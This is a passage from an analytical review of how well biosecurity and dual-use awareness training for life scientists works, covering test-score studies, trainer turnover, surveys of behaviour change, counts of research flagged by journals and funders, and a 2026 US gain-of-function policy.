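| Project 18 seminars | 453 students | To choose the correct description of laboratory biosafety | Correct answers fell from 63% to 49% |

The Thai evaluation is the largest of those with a clear gain. Siengsanan-Lamont, Kamolsiripichaiporn and colleagues (2019), in *Biosafety and Biosecurity Challenges Facing Veterinary Diagnostic Laboratories in Lower-Middle Income Countries*, report on workshops at all 11 of the country's government veterinary laboratory centres. The 492 people who attended included scientists, vets, housekeepers, gardeners and drivers. The rise in scores is very unlikely to be due to chance. The test also asked people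 to write their own definitions, which is more demanding than multiple choice. However, the questions were the same before and after the workshop, and the facilitator who marked the answers could have been more generous with the end-of-day papers if they were identifiable.

The Thai team also inspected the laboratories, most of them three times between late 2017 and early 2019. They found food and drink stored there, staff using mobile phones while processing samples, and people wearing simple hygienic masks for work on dangerous strains of avian influenza. Only a couple of the 11 centres had filed any accident reports, and those had filed only a few. The test results alone would not have shown any of this. Since the team gave the workshops during the first round of inspections, some of the behaviour they saw may date from before the training. Siengsanan-Lamont and colleagues blame much of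 it on the narrow, task-by-task instruction that junior staff received on the job.

The GIBACHT fellowship involves 250 hours of study over a year, and by 2021 it had trained 109 fellows from 26 countries. In an evaluation written by the programme's own staff, 85% of fellows improved their scores. That figure doesn't show how much they improved, so a fellow who went from 40% to 90% may count the same as one who went from 70% to 80%. The staff planned to survey former fellows about longer-term results.

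The evidence from Guinea is much weaker. *Sustainable Laboratory Capacity Building After the 2014 Ebola Outbreak* relies on people's own judgement of what they understood, and only four of the 11 laboratory leaders replied. In Pakistan, the organisers of an online course gave participants similar multiple-choice questions before and after the course. *Effectiveness of international virtual training on biorisk management* presents the higher average score afterwards as proof that online training is valuable, though practice could explain some of the rise.

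The Project 18 result is the most surprising, because answering the same questions twice should have raised scores. Before the seminar, 287 of the 453 students correctly said that laboratory biosafety is about preventing accidental exposure or release, but only 220 did afterwards. More students than before linked it to deliberate misuse or to theft. On a second question, which asked them to find the false statement about laboratory biosecurity, correct answers fell from 47% to 44%. A few more students left the questions blank after the seminar, but too few to explain the fall on the biosafety question.

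Mancini suggests that many students were hearing about biosecurity for the first time and began to confuse the two terms. He thinks this may even be a good sign, because one aim was to introduce biosecurity. His explanation is plausible, since a student who has just spent an hour on deliberate misuse may well tick the answer that mentions it. But a scientist who can't tell an accident from a deliberate threat may take a concern to the wrong person. Mancini also accepts that some of the teaching materials could have been clearer. The seminars varied in language, format and content, so the average may combine results from good seminars and confusing ones.

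In the same group, 56% said they had learned about dual use, misuse and security. They may have been right, because the two test questions covered only laboratory definitions. But if the organisers had only asked students for their own opinion, they would have seen no sign of a problem.

### What a comparison group can change

Evaluations of biosecurity training that compare trained people with untrained people, or test knowledge again later, are hard to find. Recent studies of safety training for health and care workers show why the comparison and the later test both matter.

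In *Efficacy of the Web-Based Gamified Infection Control Training System* (2025), researchers randomly assigned groups of care home staff to online training or to a comparison group. The trained staff's average score for their own infection control practices rose from 40.2 to 42.8, while the comparison group's fell slightly, from 42.2 to 41.7. Knowledge and attitude scores rose a little in both groups. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. Without a comparison group, the trained staff's higher scores could have been reported as a modest benefit of the training.

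*Impact of training on waste management practices among healthcare workers* (2025) followed 100 trained workers and a comparison group of 100 for six months. The trained group's knowledge, attitudes and practices all improved between the first month and the third, and again by the sixth, which is encouraging because the gains had not faded. But the comparison group's attitudes and practices also improved between the third month and the sixth. Workers may have learned from each other or from the repeated questionnaires, or something else may have changed at work. Unless the trained group improved more than the comparison group, the later gains are weak evidence that the course caused them.

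*Evaluating the effectiveness of the SHEL model in reducing occupational exposure risks* (2026), another study of emergency staff, compared two kinds of training in how to avoid exposure to hazards at work. The groups started with similar scores, but six months later, staff whose course also covered equipment, surroundings and colleagues scored higher than those taught standard procedures. This suggests that differences between formats can last for months, though the researchers used past records and did not randomly assign people to the courses. There was also no test straight after the training, so the study can't show how much of the original gain either group kept.

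None of these courses was about dual-use research. Their results are a reason to be suspicious of small gains measured without a control group, but they don't show that the larger gains in biosecurity courses aren't real. If a group's median score more than doubles in a few days, the teaching probably caused most of the increase, though that doesn't show how much people remember a year later.

### Azerbaijan: the same laboratories a year later

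The Azerbaijani training was part of the Cooperative Biological Engagement Program, through which the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency helps about 20 countries secure dangerous pathogens and detect outbreaks. From 2013, Bechtel National, the contractor in charge, gave staff at 12 laboratories an annual refresher course in biosafety and biosecurity. Trainees took the same test at the start and end of the course. Tests in the wider programme usually had about 25 questions, mostly multiple choice with some true or false.

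| Year | Trainees | Median score before | Median score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 97 | 30% | 75% |
| 2014 | 99 | 57% | 82% |

The 2014 trainees started 27 points higher than the 2013 trainees had. If they had all been the same people, the persistence formula would give (57 − 30) ÷ (75 − 30), meaning that 60% of the gain had lasted. But only 53% of the 2014 group had also attended in 2013, and the other 47% should have pulled the starting score down.

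It is possible to work out roughly what the 2014 group would have scored if nobody had forgotten anything. Suppose that the returning trainees still scored 75%, and that the newcomers knew as little as the 2013 group had at first and scored 30%. The expected starting score is then:

(0.53 × 75) + (0.47 × 30) ≈ 54

The actual score was 57%, slightly higher than the estimate of what the group would have scored with perfect memory. Since people forget some of what they learn, something other than retention probably helped.

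Johnson and colleagues suggest that trained staff had passed on what they knew to new colleagues. This is plausible in a small laboratory, and would be a real benefit of the course. Returning trainees may also have remembered the test, if the organisers reused the questions. The people who stayed in their jobs and came back may have been the more capable ones, and the newcomers may have started out better informed than the 2013 group. By 2015, local Bechtel staff were also visiting each laboratory twice a month to watch how people worked and to mentor them where necessary. If those visits had already begun in 2013, the trainees were still learning between the two courses.

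The newcomers' starting score matters a lot, but the published figures don't separate it from the returning trainees' score. Working the same calculation backwards gives the score the newcomers would have needed for the group to reach 57%.

| Share of the 2013 gain that returning trainees kept | Their score at the start of 2014 | Score the newcomers would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 75% | 37% |
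| Three-quarters | 64% | 49% |
| Half | 53% | 62% |
| None | 30% | 87% |

The bottom row is hard to believe, because the newcomers would have had to know more before the course than the group as a whole knew after it. Some of the learning probably lasted a year, but the returning trainees could have lost half of their gains if the newcomers had learned a good deal from colleagues or elsewhere.

These sums are only a rough check, because medians don't average the way means do. If 53 returning trainees all scored 75% and 47 newcomers all scored 30%, the mean would be about 54%, but the median would be 75%, because the person in the middle of the ranking would be a returning trainee. With a more realistic spread of scores, the median could fall anywhere between 30% and 75%. A median of 57% is therefore compatible with perfect memory and untrained newcomers, and also with a fair amount of forgetting,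 so it can't prove that knowledge spread between colleagues.

The organisers could probably have got a better answer by comparing the scores of the 50 or so returning trainees across the two years, since the programme kept a database of attendance and scores for each course. Johnson and colleagues instead planned to see whether starting scores rose again in 2015. They also planned later questionnaires and tests for the doctors, vets and epidemiologists on the other courses. Johnson and colleagues worked for contractors and other organisations based in Baku, and one of them was employed by Bechtel, which was running the training. They therefore had good access to the data but were not fully independent.

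Other evaluators have also surveyed former trainees. *Measuring training effectiveness of laboratory biosafety program* uses a 2015 survey of people who had taken courses as early as 2008. *Summary of the East Africa Training Consortium Biorisk Management Practices* (Wilder, Mancini and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of trainees in East Africa. Both surveys covered what people did at work, so they can't show how much trainees remembered from their courses.

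### The loss of trainers

If knowledge fades or staff leave, somebody has to keep teaching. The Azerbaijani government was due to take over the whole programme in January 2016, and Bechtel prepared local trainers to run it. Each local trainer first watched a foreign trainer give a course, then taught a growing share of later courses until they could teach a whole one.

Many of the trainers left before the handover. The health ministry named 27 in the autumn of 2014, and by the following April only 13 were still in the role, along with two replacements. The veterinary service began with 20, removed five, and added three, one of whom it later removed. Of the 47 original trainers, 28 remained after little more than half a year. Some had left their jobs and others had too much else to do. Every replacement had to learn the material and how to teach it, with less time to practise before the foreign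 trainers went home.

The causes went beyond the course. State salaries were low, so the laboratories struggled to recruit and keep young people. In a 2011 review, 42% of the 110 staff who gave their age were over 50. An institute retrained health ministry doctors every five years and could take on the new courses, but the veterinary service had no equivalent.

Turnover among the trainees was probably also high. If 53% of the 99 people on the 2014 refresher course, or about 52, had attended the year before, then about 45 of the 97 people trained in 2013 did not return, though some may have been busy that week. A laboratory loses about as much knowledge when a trained person leaves as when that person forgets everything, so an institute's knowledge could decline each year even if its staff remembered their training well. Annual courses for current staff address both forgetting and turnover,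 while a single seminar addresses neither.

Many other programmes depend on local teachers. GIBACHT fellows write a case study and then use it to train people at home, and the seven groups had produced 70 case studies. In Egypt, workshops have taught 42 faculty members. More recently, the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC, 2026) announced the end of the first phase of a national programme in Egypt on dual-use research and the responsible use of life science. If the 42 faculty members dropped out as fast as the Azerbaijani health ministry's trainers, about 20 would still be teaching the subject six months later. University posts may well be steadier than ministry posts, but it would be worth counting how many of the teachers are still teaching the subject a year or two later, which is much easier than testing their students.

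### Judging one's own research

The tests hardly measure whether scientists can notice a hazard in their own work, which is the point of awareness training. The gap is clearest in the results from the EUBARNet seminars. Afterwards, 88% of the students could identify the correct meaning of "dual use", but only about a quarter (48 of 180 in Mancini's chart) said yes when asked whether any of the research they studied could raise a dual-use issue. In a class of 18 in Pakistan, the answers split evenly.

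The students who said no may have been right, since much of biology has no obvious path to a weapon. Mancini points out that the answers show only that students considered the matter, because nobody checked them against an expert's view of the same research. A quarter could be too low, too high or about right. Over 80% of the students thought the seminar had improved their knowledge of the history of biological weapons, compared with 60% for the tools and policies of biosecurity.

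Even in laboratory safety, where questions have agreed answers, students found it much harder to apply a rule than to recall it. At one university in Mancini's study, the whole class could list the five kinds of measure for reducing a biological risk, but only half got more than 50% of the marks for explaining one measure's advantages and disadvantages. The exam also showed a picture of a protective mask and asked which routes of exposure it would block. Most students remembered that it protects the wearer from inhaling germs but forgot that it also covers the mouth and so protects against swallowing them, and only a quarter got more than half the marks. Students in another country, who may have been better taught, rated themselves instead of taking a test, and all of them agreed that they knew which protective equipment to choose.

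Judgement about dual use is even harder to test. One professor who taught the subject told Mancini that her students arrived with no idea what dual use meant and could answer an exam question on it by the end. She examined students on unfamiliar cases in the rest of her course, but she had too few examples to do this for dual use, and she feared that students would only repeat the story from the lecture. She thought awareness might not be enough if they met a dual-use problem in their own work.

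Essays come closer to testing judgement. Mancini and a colleague set one for 25 master's students after a module on security issues in neuroscience. The students could either describe their country's position on the chemical and biological weapons treaties or find a case of possible misuse and propose ways to prevent it. Twenty chose the treaties. The five who chose a case averaged 84 out of 100 for critical thinking, against 78 for the rest, but they had volunteered for the harder task and were probably more confident. The marks reflect what they could do with time to read and a lecturer's prompt to look for a problem, a prompt that working scientists don't get.

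A fairer test would give scientists short descriptions of projects like their own, some hazardous and some harmless, and compare their judgements with those of independent reviewers. It would need to cover the kinds of harm that people tend to overlook. When Greene and colleagues asked 17 life scientists which targets of harm they had ever considered, the scientists named the public most often, and crops, farm animals and wildlife much less often. A course could teach a plant scientist to recognise the mousepox case without making her any better at judging whether her own work might damage crops.

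## What trained scientists later did differently

A high test score means little if the scientist then works exactly as before, and few organisers have checked whether trained scientists changed how they work. The most direct evidence comes from a small American survey that asked scientists what they had changed in their research and what had prompted them. Most other evaluations report that trained people went on to teach others, which is easier to count but doesn't show that they did research more carefully.

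### Seminars at the US national laboratories

In autumn 2006, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory held sessions for the US Department of Energy at nine national laboratories, covering the Biological Weapons Convention, dual-use research and codes of conduct. *Education and Outreach in the Life Sciences* (Burkbank, Wijesinha Rose and colleagues, 2008) reports the web survey that followed. The team invited attendees and other laboratory contacts, and encouraged them to forward the link. The invitations reached 173 inboxes, and the team received 47 usable responses, 27 of them from attendees.

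One question asked whether respondents had changed how they conducted or managed research in the past two years because someone might misuse it for bioterrorism. Thirty-six of the 47 had changed nothing. The other 11 had made changes and could tick more than one.

| Change | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Limited conversations about their research | 8 |
| Modified a conference presentation | 5 |
| Modified a manuscript | 4 |
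| Decided against an experiment or project | 2 |
| Moved their research away from an area | 2 |
| Decided against seeking funding for a project | 1 |
| Decided against a collaboration | 1 |
| Decided against submitting a manuscript | 1 |
| Decided against presenting at a conference | 1 |

Most of these changes affected what scientists said about their work rather than the work itself. Three of the 11 named the laboratory's training as a cause, three named new guidelines, and three named their own reading; they could name more than one. Some of the other causes, such as client confidentiality, seem to be ordinary secrecy rules at a national laboratory.

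If all three who credited the training had attended it, then 3 of 27 attendees, or about 11%, thought it had changed their conduct. With so few attendees, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 2% to 29%. The respondents had chosen to reply, which probably makes 11% too high, and nobody had asked them about their conduct before the seminars. But 11% could also be too low, because a scientist who looked up the guidelines after the seminar prompted them to might have credited the guidelines instead.

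Burkbank and colleagues don't report how many people changed something they did among the 26 attendees or the 20 respondents who had not attended, so the two groups can't be compared even roughly on behavior. They do compare opinions on one proposal, and 12 of the attendees agreed that restricting what scientists disclose in personal communication would reduce the threat, compared with 5 of the others. Chance could easily explain that difference, which is also only a difference in opinion.

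Overall, 23% of respondents had changed something, compared with 15% in the larger American survey of 2007. The difference is weak evidence that the seminars had an effect, because half of the laboratory respondents said their own research had dual-use potential, so they probably had more reason than most biologists to act.

Most of the 36 who changed nothing may have had nothing to change, so they shouldn't all be counted as failures. Only two respondents said their current research fell into one of the seven categories the government's advisory board had singled out, and three didn't know.

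The seminars seem to have done more to prompt discussion. Thirty-two respondents had discussed dual-use research or codes of conduct with managers, other researchers or members of biosafety committees. Of these, 21 said that guidelines had prompted the discussions, 21 named their own reading, and ten named the training. The comparison is a little unfair to the training, since anyone could read a guideline but only 27 people had attended a seminar. Ten is 37% of the attendees, while 21 is 45% of all respondents. Even so, the seminars did no better than documents at starting discussions, though they took far more effort to deliver. The survey didn't record whether the discussions led to anything.

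### Three worrying manuscripts

Of the 41 respondents who had reviewed papers for journals, three had at some point thought a manuscript contained something that could threaten national security, and none of the three told an editor.

The question covered their whole careers, so they may have read these papers long before the seminars, and Burkbank and colleagues don't say whether the three had attended. It would therefore be wrong to blame the training. But the three did recognise a possible hazard, which is what awareness training is meant to help scientists do, and they were already writing to an editor about the paper, so they could have raised the concern in one sentence.

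Reviewers may have kept quiet partly because they were unsure of the journals' rules. Twenty of the 47 respondents didn't know whether journals in their field required reviewers to consider dual-use potential, and 39 thought journals should have guidelines on publishing dual-use research. With a question about dual-use potential on the review form, reviewers wouldn't have to decide whether it was a matter for the editor. Three cases are far too few to estimate how often reviewers keep quiet. That estimate would require records from journals and committees.

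### Is a change of conduct the right test?

Burkbank and colleagues conclude that the value of education lies in raising awareness and equipping scientists to manage risk, rather than in changing their research topics or publication plans. They have a point. Little of the scientists' research was likely to be dangerous, so a seminar that persuaded a quarter of its audience to abandon their projects would probably do more harm than good.

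The questionnaire may also have missed some good risk management, because every option on its list involved dropping, withholding or altering something. A scientist who had added a safeguard, asked a biosafety committee for advice or kept a closer inventory of a strain would have had no option to select.

The survey doesn't show that the seminars produced these benefits either. It has no earlier measurement of awareness, and it didn't measure how well anyone managed a risk. Managing risk is also a kind of conduct, so any improvement should have been observable. Without that evidence, judging the training by awareness instead of conduct makes it very hard to fault. Attendees were lukewarm compared with the audiences of most other courses. Twelve of the 27 gave the training materials one of the top two marks out of five, and eight gave them one of the bottom two.

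### What professors noticed in their students

Mancini looked for changes in behaviour by interviewing nine professors between 2014 and 2016. All had taught the subject to their own students and had spent at least a year in projects he had coordinated or joined. They were therefore enthusiasts talking to a colleague about their shared work, and he does not claim that their experience was typical.

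One professor compared doctoral students who had received the new teaching during their master's degrees with others who had not. The professor said the few trained students behaved "very differently" in how they used solvents, handled chemicals and protected themselves. This is the closest the interviews come to a comparison group, but the professor knew who had taken the course and gave no counts. The differences also concerned laboratory safety rather than misuse.

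Other professors described students who had started asking awkward questions. At one university, lecturers complained that students now knew too much, because they asked why the laboratory disposed of a cancer-causing substance the way it did. Elsewhere, a student would walk into the laboratory and ask whether people were really supposed to be doing things like that. These stories are more encouraging than high test scores, since the students were raising concerns with people who could act on them.

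The evidence on dual-use research is weaker. One professor said that students used to say they saw no ethical problems in research projects, but now identified risks and made good suggestions. Many still gave only their personal views and needed to learn to argue a case. These students were doing coursework, though. When Mancini asked the same professor about changes in behaviour, the professor replied that it was hard to say and might take another two years.

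Some of the professors doubted that trained students could change much on their own. One said that a student may know the correct procedure and then hear from a senior colleague that there is no need to bother with it. Another wanted to retrain existing staff at the same time, so that new graduates would not meet people who had worked the old way for 20 years without an accident.

After attending a workshop, one professor whose laboratory worked with fairly mild pathogens told students to catalogue their materials and leave a note whenever they took something from the freezer, so that they would notice if anything went missing. This was a modest biosecurity measure, and it happened because the professor had the authority to give the instruction. It is only one case, but it suggests that training the head of a laboratory may change more than training its students.

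To measure results, Mancini proposed indicators such as laboratory infections, thefts, losses and the availability of safeguards. The professors offered examples and opinions but no counts. Mancini acknowledges that evidence on behaviour and results is scarce, but still concludes that education could reduce the risk of deliberate disease. He argues, for instance, that it could make scientists less likely to join a weapons programme and better at spotting a dangerous colleague. Both effects are plausible, but nine interviews with teachers can't show whether education has them.

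### What trained teachers went on to teach

Mancini has firmer evidence about the teachers. He judged their training on the same four levels, but for a teacher, "behaviour" means teaching the subject to students and "results" means that the university formally includes it in the curriculum. A programme can therefore succeed at all four levels without changing how any researcher works in the laboratory.

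Several projects did well on that measure. The professor who taught dual use as part of a cell biology course kept the lecture, built around the mousepox experiment, and regularly set an exam question on it. Staff at the University of Granada in Spain and Quaid-i-Azam University in Pakistan were still organising seminars in 2016, after the projects had ended. Quaid-i-Azam also introduced a core course in bioethics and dual-use education for master's students in biotechnology, with an optional course in biosafety and biosecurity. In another country, a national commission had to approve any change to a degree, so professors could at first offer only seminars. A later reform of higher education let them introduce accredited modules, and one professor said that a good part of the country's universities now taught biosafety, biosecurity and dual use.

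Formal status matters because an informal lecture can disappear when the lecturer changes. One professor was about to hand over a course that included a small part on these subjects, and didn't know whether a colleague would keep it. Another university wrote an ethics goal into each course in its biology programmes, so that future lecturers would have to teach and assess it. It did this after a government audit found that almost no university in the country met the national requirement on ethics. Its students had weakened its case, because when asked what they had learned, they remembered that there had been a seminar but not what it covered.

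It is hard to say how much of this teaching the training caused. Several professors said the projects had introduced them to the subject or shaped what they taught, and one had never thought about the subject before. But one university had decided to add a course on biological risks before its staff were trained to design one. The interviews also provide little information about the people who went home and taught nothing. Mancini's workshops for teachers had about 100 places in total, and he writes that many participants did not or could not follow up to the same extent. Some faced rigid curricula. At the university with the ethics goals, some lecturers refused to teach the new material.

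### The US academies' institutes

A 2009 workshop in Warsaw found that too few university staff could teach dual-use issues, according to the US National Academies, which then set out to increase the number of teachers. A US State Department biosecurity programme agreed to pay for a two-year pilot in the Middle East and North Africa, according to the National Academies' *The NRC's MENA Project*.

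The National Research Council's *Developing Capacities for Teaching Responsible Science in the MENA Region* (2013) reports that the first institute, held in Aqaba, Jordan, in September 2012, had 28 participants from Algeria, Egypt, Jordan, Libya and Yemen. They practised active teaching methods and developed materials for their own classes. A chapter of the report describes how they then applied what they had learned. Some competed for grants to support this work.

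Applicants had to agree in advance to use at least one of the institute's materials in their teaching the following semester. If all 28 did so, that would be useful, but it would be weak evidence that the institute had persuaded them, because they had already promised to do it. The number still using the materials two years later, when they were no longer obliged to, would be more informative. The National Academies' *Evaluation, Insights, and Realities* covers a survey that asked participants whom they taught and why they had come. The answers help show whether the institute had recruited the right people, since someone who teaches large undergraduate classes can reach more students than an administrator can.

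TWAS, an international science academy, hosted a second institute in May 2014 for staff from Egypt, Lebanon, Morocco and Yemen. Applicants again had to promise to use the materials, but this time they had to apply in teams of two or three, preferably from the same institution. A teacher with a supportive colleague nearby may find it easier to add a new topic to the curriculum, and the topic is more likely to survive if one of them leaves. In Azerbaijan, 19 of 47 local trainers had dropped out in just over half a year.

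According to the Bibliotheca Alexandrina's *Reunion Meeting of the 2nd MENA Educational Institute on Responsible Science*, participants who had received grants met the institute's staff in Amman in February 2015 to discuss how they had applied what they learned. Such a meeting is a good way to find out which exercises worked in a real classroom, but a poor way to estimate how many participants taught the subject, because those attending had won grants and were reporting to the organisation that ran the institute.

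The number of students taught is also a weak guide to how much safer research becomes. Suppose one course reaches 1,000 students and leads 1% of them to handle a hazard better later, while another reaches 50 and does the same for 20%. Each changes the conduct of ten people, but counting only students would make the first look 20 times as successful.

### Fellows, master trainers and student teams

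Later programmes have also mostly counted the teaching that participants went on to do. Since its third year, the GIBACHT fellowship has required fellows to run training sessions at their own institutions and write a short report on each. Fellows have set up training in Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan and Ghana, among other places. *The GIBACHT fellowship* uses the reports as its evidence on behaviour but acknowledges that they are not strictly objective. It also notes that fellows can apply what they learned only if conditions at work allow it.

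*Success Story*, a news item from BNITM, the German tropical medicine institute that coordinates the fellowship, states that the programme's evaluation found participants had contributed to better biosafety and biosecurity practices in their home countries. However, the evaluators had only planned to investigate whether participants had done so. BNITM says the fellowship's funding period ended in 2025, which may make a long follow-up harder.

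Some fellows collected data while they were teaching. Rutebemberwa, Aku and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons for and barriers to biosafety and biosecurity training in health-related organizations*, used these sessions to ask people why they needed training and what the barriers to it were. The study confirms that fellows passed the training on. A second visit to the same organisations, to ask what staff now did differently, would have shown much more about the programme's effect.

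Pakistan's biosafety association has run a larger version of the same idea since 2014. *A Cross-Sectional Survey to Assess Biorisk Management System* describes how it taught 60 professionals and sent the best of them on to further courses, where examiners assessed how well they could present a topic. Each participant was expected to train at least seven more people and report back, which would add at least 420 people if all 60 did so. Assessing the trainers' teaching was sensible, because trainers pass on their mistakes too. But the course taught the fundamentals of biosafety, so even confirming that all 420 were trained would show little about how scientists handle dual-use research.

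In *Biosafety Initiatives in BMENA Region* (2016), Khan, Ahmed and colleagues tried to assess the impact of biosafety programmes in the broader Middle East and North Africa between 2001 and 2013. They searched for records of seminars, workshops, policy documents and scientific cooperation, and surveyed scientists online. These methods can show where activity took place and what scientists thought of it, but not whether the programmes changed laboratory practice.

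Follow-ups of student competition teams are harder still to find. In the International Genetically Engineered Machine (iGEM) competition, student teams build biological systems, and the FBI has talked to them there about security. *Preventing Biological Threats* (Whitby, Novossiolova and colleagues, 2015) lists security projects from the competition, but students who choose such projects may have been interested in security before they met anyone from the FBI. It would be more revealing to follow the teams that chose other topics and see whether any later redesigned a risky project or asked for advice about one.

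## Records of reporting and review of hazardous research

Journals, funders and government agencies have published counts of the research they flagged for possible misuse. The numbers are tiny, which could mean that little research is hazardous, that few scientists recognise a hazard, or that those who do don't report it. None compares scientists who had training on misuse with scientists who didn't.

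### What journals and funders flagged

Ten years after the British seminars began, *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) collected the figures that journals and funders had disclosed. Some of these figures concern "dual-use research of concern", a narrower American category for work whose results someone could directly misapply to cause harm.

| Who was looking | Period | What they looked at | What they flagged |
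|---|---|---|---|
| Journals of the American Society for Microbiology | After 2003 | A sample of 16,000 manuscripts | 3, which got an extra security review |
| Nature Publishing Group | 2005–2008 | 74,000 biology submissions | 28, none of them rejected for this reason |
| Wellcome Trust, a British funder | To the end of 2006 | Grant applications | 3, none judged a concern on balance |
| Wellcome Trust | 2009 to early 2014 | Grant applications | 2, both turned down on scientific merit |
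| US National Institutes of Health (NIH), outside projects | Early 2012 | 381 projects using high-consequence pathogens or toxins | 10 |
| NIH, in-house projects | Early 2012 | 404 projects of the same kind | 0 |

The microbiology journals flagged about one manuscript in 5,300, Nature Publishing Group about one in 2,600, and NIH about one outside project in 38. NIH's rate is much higher at least partly because NIH counted only projects with dangerous agents. The two publishers' rates aren't strictly comparable either, because one publisher counted papers it sent for extra review and the other counted papers in which it saw any dual-use potential.

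Many other journals had no system for counting such papers. David Resnik and colleagues at a US government institute surveyed 400 randomly chosen life science journals, and 155 replied. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, 7.7% of these (about 12 journals) had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and 5.8% (about nine) had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years. One editor had handled papers that turned out to be dual-use but had never heard the term. If such an editor reports no cases, that is little evidence that there were none. Resnik and colleagues wanted more journals to adopt policies, but Rappert objects that they never checked whether the existing reviews had changed anything.

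Denmark was one of the first countries to pass a specific biosecurity law, and its biosecurity centre licenses projects that produce technology with direct weapons potential. Even so, the centre told Rappert in 2014 that it had not identified any publications of concern.

A difference between Germany and the Netherlands in how many cases reach a committee or adviser could reflect the codes scientists are supposed to follow as much as their awareness. Oeschger and Jenal compared eight codes and guidance documents. The rules of the Max Planck Society, which runs many of Germany's research institutes, include the option of giving up research with disproportionate risks even when it is legal. A scientist who did so while planning a project might never consult one of Germany's committees on security-relevant research, so the most cautious decision would go unrecorded. The German Research Foundation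 instead stresses unrestricted communication. The Dutch science academy's code proposes that scientists be obliged to raise suspicions of misuse, which would create a record if they complied.

### Why reviewers found so little

The low counts puzzled Rappert because the US government had spent billions of dollars on biodefence research since 2001, much of it on work that one might expect reviewers to flag. He suggests several possible causes, and better education would address only some of them.

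One possible explanation for the low counts is that scientists don't recognise the hazards. A weakness of both the 2003 National Academies plan and the framework that a US advisory board proposed in 2007 was that they relied on a project's lead scientist to spot the problem first. Rappert accepts that more awareness could, in theory, change the pattern of results. This is the best argument for expecting education to raise the counts.

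Another explanation is that reviewers look at one paper or project at a time. Most science builds on earlier work, so a scientist can usually answer that previous papers had already made any danger apparent. The mousepox researchers argued that other people's earlier experiments, and their own later ones, also indicated how to make viruses deadlier, yet hardly anyone paid attention to those. The 2005 papers on the 1918 influenza virus followed a long line of funded and published research. Someone reviewing the whole programme could have raised questions years before those papers reached the journals. A course could teach scientists to think about where a line of research is heading, but they would still need somewhere to raise concerns before there is a manuscript.

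Training would probably help less with weighing a risk than with spotting it. Reviewers have to guess who might misuse a result, for what and when, usually with no information about such people. They also tend to assume research will bring benefits, but expect anyone who sees a risk to prove it.

In 2011, two research groups submitted papers showing how a mutated form of H5N1 avian influenza could spread through the air between ferrets. The US advisory board recommended leaving out certain details, but in March 2012 it reversed this recommendation, by 12 votes to 6 for one of the papers. Its members knew a great deal about dual-use research and still disagreed. As far as Rappert could tell in 2014, no formal civilian review since 2003 had ultimately concluded that a project's risks outweighed its benefits. Education is more likely to increase the number of projects scientists submit for review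 than the number reviewers stop.

Scientists also deal with some hazards before any formal review. Rappert points to the 2007 American survey, in which scientists reported acting on dual-use worries far more often than journals or funders had raised any. He also describes researchers who discovered a new type of botulinum toxin with no effective treatment. They consulted several government agencies and persuaded a journal to publish their 2013 papers without the genetic sequence, which they intended to withhold until there was an antitoxin. If training led more scientists to redesign risky experiments at the planning stage, fewer hazardous papers could reach journals.

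The number of reports could also depend on what a course teaches about how common hazards are. In training cases prepared for its staff in 2009, NIH said that dual-use research "is expected to be very rare". That was a reasonable caution against treating ordinary research as a weapons risk, but it could also make someone hesitate to report a real hazard.

### What a low count can mean

The number of reports is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose 20 of an institute's projects deserve a misuse review. There will be 4 reports if its scientists recognise and report 20% of those projects, and 16 if they recognise and report 80%. An outsider who sees only the number of reports doesn't know how many projects deserved review, and so can't tell what share of them scientists reported.

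| Hypothetical situation | Projects that deserve review | Share reported | Harmless projects also reported | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists miss most hazards | 20 | 20% | 0 | 4 |
| Scientists catch most hazards | 20 | 80% | 0 | 16 |
| Scientists catch most hazards, but there are few | 5 | 80% | 0 | 4 |
| Scientists miss most hazards and raise false alarms | 20 | 20% | 12 | 16 |

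An institute that files 4 reports of potentially hazardous research may be careless, or it may do safer research than others. If the number rises to 16 after a course, the scientists may have become better at spotting hazards, or they may have started reporting harmless projects as a precaution.

The best way to find out is to have independent experts re-review projects that nobody reported. Suppose they read a random quarter of them. Where scientists had reported only 4 of the 20 hazards, the other 16 would be among the 996 unreported projects, and the experts would find about 4 of them. Multiplying by four gives an estimate of 16 missed hazards, so the share reported would be:

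4 ÷ (4 + 16) = 20%

Where scientists had reported 16 of the 20, only 4 hazards would remain and the experts would find about one.

At a single institute, chance could easily obscure the difference. If scientists had missed 16 hazards, the experts would still find one or none about 6% of the time. If scientists had missed only 4, the experts would find two or more about a quarter of the time. Across ten such institutes, the experts would find about 40 hazards in the first case and about 10 in the second, a difference much harder to explain by chance.

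This works only if the experts can agree on what deserves review, and the vote on H5N1 suggests they often won't. At least two experts should judge each project separately. The projects they judge should include some that were reported, but the experts shouldn't be told which. A standard set of criteria might make their judgements more consistent. *Dual-Use Quickscan* describes a web-based tool for assessing a project's dual-use potential, which could serve as a starting point.

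### The American rules of 2026

The United States may soon collect some of this information. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means work that could seriously harm society by making a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, such as helping it spread or evade a vaccine. Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the project meets the definition or potentially could. The university must then confirm that this judgment is correct.

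An independent federal body will review the potential cases and can randomly audit up to 25% of the negative statements each year. Funding agencies must also look for hazardous projects that scientists and universities failed to identify, at least among the proposals they are considering. Together, these checks could produce the first good estimate of how often American scientists overlook a hazard. But the federal body could choose to audit very few statements, and although the policy requires it to publish its recommendations on projects, it doesn't have to publish its audit results.

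Universities have 180 days, until the middle of January 2027, to set up review boards and develop the compulsory annual training. They must also keep a record of everyone who accepts and complies with the policy. If reports rise in 2027, the increase will be hard to attribute to the training alone, because at about the same time scientists will have acquired a legal duty to judge their projects and faced penalties for misjudging them.

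Comparisons with earlier years will also be difficult. The 2014 rules applied to 15 listed pathogens and toxins and seven types of experiment, while the new policy covers any biological agent that could lead to one of seven outcomes. Scientists could therefore report more projects without being any better at recognising hazards. The older categories are still relevant, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* noted similarities between them and the activities covered by the 2025 executive order behind the new policy. The policy doesn't ban purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern, so its records may show little about hazards that arise in software.

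### Training tied to a procedure in New Jersey

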